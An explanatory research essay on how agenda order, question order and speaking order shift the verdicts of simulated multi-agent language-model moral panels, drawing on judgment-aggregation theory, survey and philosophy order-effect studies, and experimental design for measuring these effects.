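Leaving out the question about the conclusion, R, can be harder to spot than a change of order. When the panel votes on P and Q and then turns to R, the agents can at least object that most of them reject R, but if nobody asks about R, the record contains no sign of disagreement. The designer can check for such disagreement by asking each agent, in a separate prompt, whether it accepts R.

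Dietrich shows that complete protection from this kind of manipulation is almost impossible. When there is more than one question, the choice of questions can reverse at least one answer, whether the group states it or only implies it, unless one member decides everything or the result ignores the votes.

Weaker protection is possible for questions like P, Q and R. Suppose the panel records "yes" only if every agent says yes, and "no" otherwise. Everyone accepts R exactly when everyone accepts both P and Q, so the recorded answers are always consistent. Neither changing the order of the questions nor omitting one can reverse a recorded answer. List's theorem does not rule this out, because the rule treats "yes" and "no" differently.

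However, the rule is strongly biased towards "no". The promise panel would record that she broke no promise and that breaking one would not have been wrong, although every agent accepts at least one of P and Q. The rule is also sensitive to wording. If Q were reworded to state that breaking a promise here is permissible, "no" would become the stricter answer, and the results could be inconsistent again.

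Dietrich shows that majority answers are always consistent when the questions form a single scale, so that a yes to one implies a yes to the next. For example, the panel could ask whether it is permissible to break the promise for a sprained wrist, a broken wrist or a life-threatening injury. An agent that would excuse her for a sprain should also excuse her for anything worse. A designer could therefore avoid the dilemma by asking how serious the stranger's need must be, but this leaves out the contractualist's point about what the promise covered.

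### Voting on reasons or on the verdict

If the panel has to choose, it can let the agents vote on the reasons or on the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls the first procedure premise-based (the group votes on P and Q and derives R) and the second conclusion-based (the group votes only on R). The premise-based procedure gives the same verdict as putting R last, and the conclusion-based procedure gives the same verdict as putting R first.

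The premise-based procedure gives the panel reasons that support its verdict. Courts need such reasons because they have to justify their decisions, and a moral panel needs them if its findings will guide later cases. But the procedure can produce a verdict that most agents reject, and it gives agents an incentive to vote strategically on the premises.

With the conclusion-based procedure, the majority gets the verdict it believes in, and no agent gains by misreporting its view. But the panel can't explain its verdict, because the consequentialist and the contractualist reject R for reasons that contradict each other.

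The procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose P and Q have correct answers, and each agent independently gets each one right 60% of the time. The table shows how often the panel is right about R.

| Correct answers | Premise-based, 3 agents | Conclusion-based, 3 agents | Premise-based, 101 agents | Conclusion-based, 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true | 42% | 30% | 96% | under 1% |
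| only one true | 77% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |
| neither true | 88% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

Voting on the conclusion is slightly better at clearing an innocent act and much worse at recognising a wrong one. When the act is wrong, an agent has to get both premises right to accept R. With a large panel, the premise-based procedure is clearly better overall. With three agents, the choice depends on how likely the act is to be wrong and which mistake is more serious. The calculation assumes that Q has a correct answer and that agents with different moral theories are all trying to find it, which many philosophers would dispute.

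The two procedures are hard to combine. In *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin ask when a group can decide each premise separately and also respect any unanimous view on the other statements. When the statements are logically connected in certain ways, only a dictatorship or rule by a fixed subgroup can do both.

As with a cycle, the designer can also just report that the panel's answers to P and Q conflict with its answer to R.

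### How hard it is to find a favourable order

Computer scientists have asked whether groups might be protected from a manipulative chair because the best order of votes is too hard to calculate. Conitzer, Lang and Xia (2009), in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections via the Agenda?*, found that this calculation is computationally hard in most cases when the votes are on related issues.

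*Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt, 2021) studies processes like List's, with majority voting and other thresholds. It shows that deciding whether some order leads to a given answer is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe these problems are harder than any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result holds even with two voters, because the difficulty comes from the logical connections between the statements.

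These results describe the worst case as the number of statements grows, so they offer little protection to a small panel. Three statements have only six possible orders. Ten have 3,628,800, but Baumeister and colleagues show that instead of trying them all, the designer can find a consistent set of majority-supported answers that implies the desired one, and then put those questions first. With ten statements, there are at most 1,024 sets to check. On the promise panel, the majority answers are P, Q and "not R". P and Q together imply R, so asking about P and Q first ensures that the panel accepts R.

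A designer can also reverse a conclusion by accident, for example by asking about the facts, then the principle and then the verdict because that order seems natural. It is one of the two orders that lead this panel to condemn the act.

### When a simulated panel works this way

List's process requires someone to record each answer as settled and keep later answers consistent with it. An ordinary debate transcript doesn't make earlier answers binding, so agents can read that most of the panel accepted P and still reject what follows from it.

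A moderator could easily make the panel's earlier answers constrain its later ones. In one format that Kaesberg describes, agents communicate only with a moderator. If the moderator wrote "the panel has established that she broke a promise" into every later prompt and told the agents to build on it, the panel would come close to List's model. To match the model exactly, software could work out what the settled answers imply and skip any vote whose result they already determine.

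Other designs leave disagreements open. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) gives its agents a shared workspace that tracks unresolved tensions, and lets them introduce new evidence before they decide. In such a system, the panel could note the conflict between its views on P, Q and R without overruling any of them.

The conclusion also depends on what the group does when a new answer conflicts with an old one. List mentions a priority-to-the-present rule, under which the new answer stands and the group revises an earlier one. If the promise panel took R last under this rule, it would reject R and have to withdraw its answer to P or Q. With the same order of questions, the panel can therefore condemn the act or clear it, depending on whether the moderator lets the agents reopen settled points.

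No published experiment seems to have tested how question order affects a panel of language models when its conclusions on earlier sub-questions are binding. The closest design is in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), where five agents take turns debating health financing for 20 rounds and see a record of one another's preferences and confidence. But the agents choose between three complete policies rather than judging a series of linked statements, and their earlier preferences don't bind them.

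A direct test would need little compute. The experimenter could ask each agent about P, Q and R in separate prompts, use the answers to predict the result for each of the six orders, and then run the panel in each order. In half of the runs, the moderator would treat majority answers as binding. In the other half, it would report them but say that every question remained open. If the panel accepted R only when it came last and only when the answers were binding, List's model would explain the result. If the order had the same effect when every question remained open, the earlier answers would probably be changing the agents' own views.

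## How answering one question changes the answer to the next

The order of questions can affect the promise panel's answers even when the moderator leaves every question open. An agent that has just agreed that the woman broke a promise may be more inclined to say that breaking it was wrong. Here the agent's own view changes, whereas binding sub-conclusions overrule agents without changing their views. The effect also differs from an agent's inertia across debate rounds, because the second question is new.

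### The Clinton and Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half answered about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives the share who said yes.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
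| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points in the first answers but by only three in the second, as each man's rating moved towards the other's.

Simple copying would almost reproduce these figures. Suppose 40% of people repeat their first answer, and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. Gore's rating in second place would then be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68%, or 61%, and Clinton's would be 57%. But if people's opinions of the two men were otherwise unrelated, 30% would answer yes for one and no for the other, and only about 22% did. If people were copying, the size of the order effect should also depend on the gap between the first-place ratings. Kang cites an analysis of many other surveys that found almost no relation between the two.

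Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, favour a different explanation, in which people often have no stored opinion to report and so construct one when asked, drawing partly on the answer they have just given. This predicts smaller order effects on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones, which are the kind moral panels tend to get. In two field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, order effects on opinions about political issues shrank as election day approached, which fits the prediction.

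### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Order also affects moral judgments, including those of professional ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of scenarios to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In their best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad.

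People who read Push first tended to condemn pushing and then rate flipping the switch as about equally bad. Those who read Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch but still condemned pushing. As a result, more people rated the two acts the same when Push came first. The effect was about as strong among philosophers as among non-philosophers.

At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This doctrine is the standard justification for treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that philosophers endorsed it more often if they had read Switch first. The researchers could strengthen the effect with a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck, in which the same careless act causes harm in one scenario but not in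 the other. Endorsement was 70% when both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference and 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among ethics specialists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%.

The 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, had 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. It added a scenario called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

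| Result | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers who rated the two acts the same | 54% | 73% |
| 2012, philosophers who endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| 2015, all respondents who rated the two acts the same | 24% | 45% |
| 2015, philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% (Push or Drop) |

In the follow-up, the average rating of Switch worsened from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds and consider other versions of each case before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these cases. Among specialists in ethics, the share who rated the acts the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. The share rose from 42% to 52% among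 other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The effect on the general principle did not reappear in the follow-up. But the follow-up used different accompanying scenarios, and only 66 philosophers new to this research took the version closest to the original, which is too few to settle the question. So there is good evidence that the order of cases changes how people judge them, but mixed evidence on whether it changes the principles they later endorse.

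Asking the panel about a blatant broken promise first could make it either harsher or more lenient about the injured stranger. It may be more lenient because the stranger's case seems mild by contrast. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in language models, cites research from the 1960s in which people judged a bad deed less severely after a worse one. Its own experiments presented each dilemma separately, so they don't show which tendency is stronger in models.

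### Fixing a model's first answer

People who answer yes to the first question in a survey differ in other ways from those who answer no, so it is hard to isolate the first answer's influence on the next. With a language model, an experimenter can write the first answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this for 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models had between half a billion and about 73 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

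Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of four kinds of thing: activities, foods, animals and social groups. With 30 examples of each kind, asking every pair of questions in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs. In one conversation, the model's first answer to "Is chess a sport?" was "Yes". In another it was "No". The two conversations were otherwise identical up to the second question, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong measured

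shift = log-odds of "yes" to question 2 after "yes" − log-odds of "yes" to question 2 after "no"

A positive shift means the first answer moves the second in the same direction. For example, if the contractualist says that breaking the promise was wrong 62% of the time after answering "yes" to the previous question and 38% of the time after answering "no", the shift is about 1.

In 21 of the models, changing the first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, a very small Qwen model, the average change was 71 points.

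#### One direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. We can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong subtracted the point for an inserted "No" from the point for an inserted "Yes" to get a direction in that space. Each question has its own direction, but the directions within a model share a large component, even across topics as different as foods and politicians.

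Armstrong tested whether the shift depends on this shared direction by setting each point's position along it to a constant, which erases the information in that direction. At most 17% of the shift remained in any model, while erasing a random direction left between 75% and 100% of it. The first answer's influence therefore depends mostly on one direction in each model.

Which way the second answer moves depends mainly on how the model uses the stored information when it reaches the second question. The direction doesn't determine this. Armstrong moved the internal state a fixed distance towards "yes" and recorded whether the next answer moved towards "yes" or "no".

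| Model | Questions that moved the opposite way, base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 43% |

Instruction tuning further trains a text predictor, or base model, to turn it into an assistant. Another assistant built on the same Qwen3 4B base moved the opposite way on 96% of questions. Changing only this model's opening instructions reversed the effect. Its first answer shifted the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs when it was told to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey, and in 81% when it was told to be a helpful assistant.

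It makes sense for some answers to move in opposite directions, because a person who calls chess a sport might be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But the questions were the same under both sets of instructions, so their meaning can't explain that reversal. Armstrong's results locate the change in the parts of the model that use the stored answer, but don't explain why training or instructions alter those parts.

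Erasing the direction isn't yet practical for a moral panel. It requires access to the model's internals, and the direction also encodes part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. In two Qwen3 models, erasing it reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked alone.

Most of the questions were not moral. A few came close, such as whether most politicians are honest, but none asked for a verdict on a case, and the models answered in one word without reasoning. An agent on a moral panel also writes its own answers and usually argues for them. The study is strong evidence that an earlier answer can change a later one, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the change in the promise case. Wasson and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether order and wording affect moral judgments more in language models than in people.

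In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two large commercial models, GPT-4o and a Claude model, gave substantially different estimates of several linked probabilities when asked for them in a different order.

### When answers are too certain to test

Kang tested whether a language model shows a regularity found in human polls, where reversing the order of two questions barely changes the share of people who give them different answers. In the Clinton and Gore poll, that share was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, although the individual ratings moved by up to eight points. The same pattern holds across 72 datasets, mostly national surveys.

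Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose shifts reversed direction when the instructions changed in Armstrong's study, on 18 pairs of questions, including real survey questions, versions with the names changed and some new pairs. For each pair, Kang recorded the model's probability for each answer to the first question, then inserted each answer in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

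In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Kang counted these pairs as saturated. When the model answered as a survey respondent, seven out of eight pairs were saturated.

Near-certainty can hide an effect, because a shift in log-odds barely changes a probability that is already close to 0% or 100%. In about two-thirds of Armstrong's pairs for instruction-tuned models, the model was already at least 99% sure of its answer to the second question when asked that question alone. Measuring shifts in log-odds therefore reveals influence that counting answers would often miss.

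The measured effect of question order can also change greatly with the answer labels or the role the model is given. Kang labelled the answer options A and B, then swapped the letters. For one pair of questions, the two answers disagreed 56 points less often in the first order than in the second under one labelling, and 92 points more often under the other. For another pair, the model's answers disagreed about equally often in both orders when it evaluated the questions directly. When it played a survey respondent, they always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

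The model was clearly sensitive to order, but the test could reveal little about why. Passing it would also mean little, since a model that answered "no" to everything would show the same rate of disagreement in both orders. Kang recommends checking how spread out the answers are before interpreting them, and swapping the labels every time.

On the promise panel, a designer could first ask each question alone many times. If the Kantian always answers "wrong", the designer learns more by making the stranger's injury worse until the Kantian's answers are mixed, then testing question order with that version. A seven-point scale may also show shifts too small to change a yes/no answer.

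### Bias or learning?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman see their results as a challenge to moral philosophy. If experts' judgments depend on which case they read first, those judgments may be too unstable to support a theory.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reply that this argument conflates two effects. In an updating effect, people judge each case as they see it, and the later judgment may differ because they learned something from the earlier case. In a genuine ordering effect, people judge after seeing everything, and the order still makes a difference. Updating alone is no reason to distrust a judgment. Genuine ordering effects are more worrying, but Horne and Livengood think the evidence for them in philosophy is weak. They add that perception, memory and testimony are also sensitive to order, so rejecting every order-sensitive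 judgment would leave us with almost nothing to rely on.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, found that considering one dilemma could lead people to revise a moral belief. Push might similarly teach people something, either by making the death in Switch more vivid or by making them notice that flipping the switch also kills someone.

Schwitzgebel (2015) accepts the distinction but doubts that it excuses the philosophers, who were unlikely to learn anything new from two brief versions of a famous problem. The question about double effect also came after all the scenarios, so its result was a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. He thinks the important question is how large and common such effects are, and in the scenarios he and Cushman had tried, order changed about 10% to 20% of opinions.

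His point about double effect is the best answer to Horne and Livengood, but it rests on the one result that the 2015 follow-up did not reproduce. The ratings of Switch did replicate, but half of the participants gave them before reading the other case, so they are compatible with learning, though it is implausible that an ethics professor learned much.

In a discussion with Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Regina Rini asked why experts would form a new opinion about a famous case each time, when they should be able to remember what they think of it. Perhaps those whose answers moved had no settled view, and so might also avoid basing theories on their answers. Philosophers who reported stable views were just as sensitive to order, but Rini doubts that such reports are reliable. With a language model, we can check stability without relying on self-reports by asking the same question a hundred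 times in separate conversations.

Horne and Livengood also argue that an effect that soon wears off is unlikely to matter to philosophy outside the laboratory. That may be true for philosophers, who have years to reconsider, but a simulated panel gives its verdict in the same conversation, so a temporary effect is enough to change the verdict.

### Telling them apart in a model

If people learn from the cases, the order of the cases should not affect their final views, and this can be tested. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, discusses this property, called order independence, which follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Someone who follows the rule may still hold different views partway through, depending on the order. The prediction assumes that the order itself carries no information. Horne and Livengood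 point out that it sometimes does, as when a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. The order in which a designer lists two moral cases normally carries no such information.

The experimenter can make several other changes to test whether an agent is responding to the earlier case itself or only to having answered it. The predictions below are for the simplest version of each explanation.

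| Change to the experiment | If the earlier case gave the agent a reason | If the earlier answer merely carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first case but insert "yes" or "no" as the answer | second verdict stays the same | second verdict depends on the inserted answer |
| Show the first case without asking about it | effect remains | effect disappears |
| Ask if the second act was "permissible" instead of "wrong" | moral verdict stays the same | moral verdict may reverse |
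| Ask about both cases again at the end | final verdicts match in both orders | final verdicts still depend on the order |

The third test works because a bias towards the word "yes" would favour opposite moral judgements under the two wordings, "yes, it was wrong" under one and "yes, it was permissible" under the other.

A control with an irrelevant first text is also necessary. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding morally irrelevant material changed the probabilities of models' verdicts by about 6% to 48% on average in one set of judgments about other people's conduct. If an irrelevant story changes the verdict on the promise as much as a related case does, the related case probably isn't supplying a reason.

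Armstrong's experiment is a version of the first test, and the second answers usually depended on the inserted ones. This looks like carry-over, but it could also be reasonable inference. The main instructions told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult, and learning that this adult considers chess a sport is a good reason to revise a guess about the adult's other opinions. An agent told only to be a consequentialist could similarly use its first answer to infer which kind of consequentialist it is meant to be. Detailed instructions would leave it less to infer.

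If the agent can see its earlier answers during the final test, it may repeat them to stay consistent, and the order would appear to have a lasting effect. It is better to give the final questions to a new copy of the agent that reads both cases, in each order, but none of the earlier answers.

### Asking each question in a fresh context

The most direct remedy is to start a new conversation for each question, containing only the agent's instructions, the case and that question. An earlier answer can't influence the agent if it isn't in the input. The promise panel has three agents and three sub-questions, so it needs nine short conversations. Putting all three questions in one prompt doesn't remove the influence, because the model still writes its second answer after its first.

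Pollsters can't erase a respondent's memory of the first question, so they vary the order between people. Moore's *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?* describes a Gallup poll in which 54% of Americans thought the Bush administration had not done enough to prevent terrorist attacks and 62% thought the same of the Clinton administration. Gallup had rotated the two questions, and comparing the two orders suggested that people may actually have blamed both administrations about equally. Rotation reveals the order effect and balances it across the sample, but answering the first question can still affect how each person answers the second.

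Asking each question in a fresh context has a drawback if Horne and Livengood are right that earlier cases can supply reasons for later judgments. Asked separately, the contractualist might excuse the woman for helping someone with a sprained wrist but condemn her for helping someone with a broken one. An agent that saw both cases could notice the inconsistency and correct it, but when the cases are in separate conversations, only the designer can notice it.

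The designer can have each agent judge the cases both separately and together. The agent first judges each case in a fresh context, which gives a baseline unaffected by earlier answers. New copies of the agent then read all the cases together, without seeing the baseline judgments, and judge them in several orders. If the new judgments agree with one another but differ from the baseline, the agent has probably found a reason to revise. If they vary with the order, the designer should keep the baseline and report that the agent's view is unstable.

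Fresh contexts are easiest to use before a debate. Afterwards, the agents' final judgments should reflect the arguments they have heard, so each fresh context has to include the transcript. The designer can still give each sub-question to a separate copy of an agent, so that its vote on whether someone broke a promise doesn't affect its vote on whether that was wrong. But the transcript may contain the agent's own earlier answers, and removing them could make the other agents' replies hard to follow.

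## How much turn order alone can move a verdict

The effect of speaking order on a verdict depends on how far apart the agents' views are and how readily they follow one another. A small calculation shows how the two combine.

### Three agents and one vote

Suppose the agents on the promise panel each speak once, in turn, and the majority decides. Without hearing the others, the consequentialist would say "permissible" 80% of the time, the contractualist 50% and the Kantian 20%. Each verdict an agent hears multiplies its odds of giving the same verdict by four, so hearing one "permissible" and one "wrong" leaves its odds unchanged.

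If the consequentialist goes first and the Kantian last, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The consequentialist says "permissible" in 80% of runs. The contractualist's even odds then become four to one, so it agrees 80% of the time. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs, these two settle the vote for "permissible".
2. The consequentialist says "permissible" and the contractualist "wrong" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of runs. The reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Together, the first two agents split in 20% of runs.
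3. After a split, the Kantian has heard one verdict of each kind, so it says "permissible" at its usual rate of 20%. This adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

The panel therefore says "permissible" in 68% of runs. The same steps give the other five orders.

| First | Second | Third | Panel says "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| consequentialist | contractualist | Kantian | 68% |
| consequentialist | Kantian | contractualist | 61% |
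| contractualist | consequentialist | Kantian | 53% |
| contractualist | Kantian | consequentialist | 47% |
| Kantian | consequentialist | contractualist | 39% |
| Kantian | contractualist | consequentialist | 32% |

If the agents voted simultaneously, the figure would be 50%. The order swing is 68 − 32 = 36 percentage points.

With the contractualist at 50%, the difference between the top and bottom rows is

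(*a* − *c*) × (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)

where *a* and *c* are the consequentialist's and the Kantian's own probabilities of saying "permissible", and *k* is the multiplier for each verdict heard. The next table keeps the agents' views fixed and changes only *k*. The values 9.20, 5.21 and 1.03 are the within-round conformity estimates by Sachdeva and van Nuenen for GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude, here applied to all three agents.

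| Multiplier *k* | Order swing |
|---|---|
| 1.03 | 1 point |
| 1.5 | 12 points |
| 2 | 20 points |
| 4 | 36 points |
| 5.21 | 41 points |
| 9.20 | 48 points |

The swing can't exceed 60 points here, however large *k* gets. When *k* is very large, everyone copies the first speaker, and the first speakers' own views differ by at most 60 points.

The swing also shrinks when the agents already agree. If the three agents would say "permissible" 95%, 90% and 80% of the time on their own, perhaps because the stranger is bleeding heavily, then with *k* still at four the panel says it in 93% to 97% of runs, a swing of only 4 points.

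If the agents are identical, the order swing is zero because swapping them changes nothing, but the first speaker can still have a lot of influence. With three agents at 50% and *k* at four, the panel's verdict matches the first speaker's 90% of the time, compared with 75% when the agents vote separately. So a small order swing doesn't show that the agents are thinking independently.

Real Kantian and consequentialist agents may be much firmer than 20% and 80%. Suppose the consequentialist says "permissible" 98% of the time, the Kantian 2% and the contractualist 50%. The swing rises to 58 points, but almost all of it comes from the two orders in which the contractualist speaks second, having heard only one side. In the other four orders, the panel reaches "permissible" between 47% and 53% of the time. This suggests letting the undecided agent speak first or last, provided it weighs the two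 opposing verdicts equally. An agent that favours the most recent verdict, as GPT-4.1 may have done in the moral debates, would give an advantage to whoever speaks just before it.

### Choosing which orders to run

With three agents, a designer can run all six speaking orders. Four agents have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so for larger panels the designer has to choose which orders to run.

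The simplest way to select speaking orders is to rotate them, as in Kikuta's travel meetings, but a rotation can miss an extreme. In the first example, rotating from the order consequentialist, contractualist, Kantian gives rates of 68%, 47% and 39%. The largest difference is 29 points instead of 36 because the rotation leaves out the order most favourable to "wrong".

Under rotation, each agent also follows the same agent whenever it doesn't speak first. The contractualist comes straight after the consequentialist in two of the three orders and never straight after the Kantian. With four agents A, B, C and D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this, because each agent takes each position once and directly follows every other agent once. With three agents, balancing both position and who follows whom requires all six possible orders.

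If a debate has several stages, the speaking order may need to be balanced in each one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment in which the judges also deliberated with one another. The researchers swapped the order of the debaters' arguments. They used a similar design for the judges' discussion because each judge read its peers' arguments as a transcript.

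### Separating order from chance

The same panel can reach different verdicts on two runs even when the speaking order stays the same. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* asked a model each of 198 graduate-level science questions three times, with identical prompts and no other agents. Two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. In a related test, a model that could see its previous answer changed it 8.8% of the time when asked to answer again, and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

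Much of the apparent influence may be this kind of instability. Agents in the same study changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' positions. In 55% of these cases, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer.

An experimenter who runs each order once and counts how many verdicts change will overstate the effect of order. In the three-agent example, a run in the most favourable order and a run in the least favourable give different verdicts 56% of the time, but two runs in the same order differ 44% of the time, so order adds only the difference between these rates.

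For a case with two possible verdicts, this added disagreement equals the square of the difference between the two orders' rates of "permissible" verdicts (0.36² = 0.13). A real difference of 10 points would therefore add only one point of disagreement, which is very hard to detect. Repeating each order many times and comparing the rates directly is a better test.

The number of runs depends on the precision required. If the panel's rate is near 50% and each order has *n* runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two orders is about

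1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/*n*)

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 770 runs per order, or 4,600 debates for all six orders. A 10-point margin requires only about 190 runs per order. If the panel's verdict is "permissible" about 95% of the time, 150 runs per order are enough for a 5-point margin because the verdicts vary less.

Chance also inflates the order swing, which is the gap between the highest and lowest of several estimates. Some orders will come out high and others low by luck. If order has no effect and the true rate is 50%, six orders with 100 runs each will still show an average swing of about 13 points. With 770 runs each, the average is nearly 5 points.

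One solution is to use a first set of runs to find the two most extreme orders, then measure the difference between them in a new set. Another is to run six batches, all in the same order, and see how far apart their rates are. If the rates for the six different orders are no further apart than the rates for the six same-order batches, the experiment hasn't detected an order effect.

A study can also use many cases and run each only once per order. With 1,000 cases, if the verdict differs between two orders in 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference in overall verdict rates is about 3 points. This design can establish an average effect, but it can't identify which individual verdicts depended on order. Shifts toward "permissible" in some cases and toward "wrong" in others can also cancel out in the average. A better measure is how often the panel adopts the verdict a particular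 agent gives alone, which should rise in both kinds of case when that agent speaks in a more influential position.

### Published effects on one scale

Studies report order effects in different units, so their headline numbers can be misleading. In Xu and colleagues' strong-agent experiment, the 21-point gain in influence from speaking first applies to only about 45% of questions. As a share of all questions, the effect is roughly 0.45 × 21, or 9 points.

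Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this average. The difference varied across the 40 combinations of model pair and test with a standard deviation of 13.2 points, so the standard error of the mean is about 2 points. The 95% range is about 17 to 25 points for influence, or 8 to 11 points as a share of all questions. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because the combinations share models and questions. The researchers ran each question once per order, too few runs to tell whether order changed the answer to any particular question.

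The moral debates also had only one run per speaking order. But when Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the solo judgments, each model's share of "not at fault" verdicts varied by less than two percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain large differences across all 1,000 cases.

| Comparison | Size of order effect, all cases | Separated from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent first or last, factual questions | about 9 points | on average, but not for single questions |
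| GPT-4.1 or Claude first, three-way moral debates | roughly 5 to 30 points | on average, but not for single cases |
| Real or fake side first in *Debate-to-Detect* | at most 6 points | no, because there were no same-order reruns |
| Political debates in all six orders | not reported as a verdict | yes, for average attitudes on three of four topics |

The range in the second row is wide because the share of "not at fault" verdicts when Claude spoke first is an estimate. The row also uses only one order in which GPT-4.1 spoke first, the one with Gemini second, so it doesn't measure the average benefit of speaking first.

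The table leaves out the much larger effects that some judge models show when two finished answers swap places, because those effects don't depend on who spoke first.

### Debates in which few agents change their minds

In some recent debates, speaking order could have had little effect. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave groups of two or three agents 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mix of GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

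Every agent answered alone before the debate. The agents then replied to one another for four or five turns, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. At each turn, an agent also privately recorded its current answer. Depending on the group, between 92.2% and 96.6% of agents' final answers matched their initial ones.

In the three-agent groups, the rates at which individual agents changed their answers add up to 10% to 13%. A majority can't change unless at least one agent does, so discussion could have changed the majority in at most about one debate in eight. Qian randomized the reply order for each question but didn't compare different orders, so this limit doesn't directly measure how much order alone changes the verdict.

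Agents may have kept their answers because they already agreed. Under neutral instructions, they reported strong agreement with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. Qian tested this explanation by secretly instructing one agent in a mixed pair to oppose the other's central conclusion. Agents facing this opposition still changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates, so early agreement can't be the whole explanation.

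*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) is sometimes relevant to claims that order hardly matters, because it tested "debate order" among other factors. Its agents solved logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. Each agent first proposed a role for every character, and then the agents discussed the characters one at a time, revising their solutions after each discussion.

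The researchers compared a fixed sequence of characters with one the agents chose together. This is the order of *topics*, so the result is more relevant to agendas than to who speaks first. Across 745 debates, the choice of sequence was associated with a 3.5-point difference in accuracy, with a standard error of 1.9. The 95% range runs from just below zero to about 7 points, so the test found no clear effect but couldn't rule out a modest one. The associated difference in agreement between agents was only 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

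### Whether independent first answers explain the difference

In both of these studies, every agent gave an initial answer before reading anyone else's, but in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, only the first speaker did. This could explain why order mattered so much more there.

Qian's probability measurements support the idea. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 45.9% before stating an answer and 93.0% afterwards. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. The odds rose by factors of about 16 and 22, far more than the fourfold effect of one peer's verdict in the three-agent example.

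These figures probably overstate the effect of commitment. The models reasoned before choosing an answer in the debate, but Qian turned reasoning off when measuring the probabilities. Some of the increase may have come from the models seeing the result of that earlier reasoning.

We can add commitment to the three-agent calculation. Suppose the agents first answer separately and then revise once, in turn. An agent's previous verdict multiplies its odds of repeating that verdict by 16, and the latest verdict from each of the other two still multiplies its odds of agreeing with that verdict by four. The order swing falls from 36 points to about 1.

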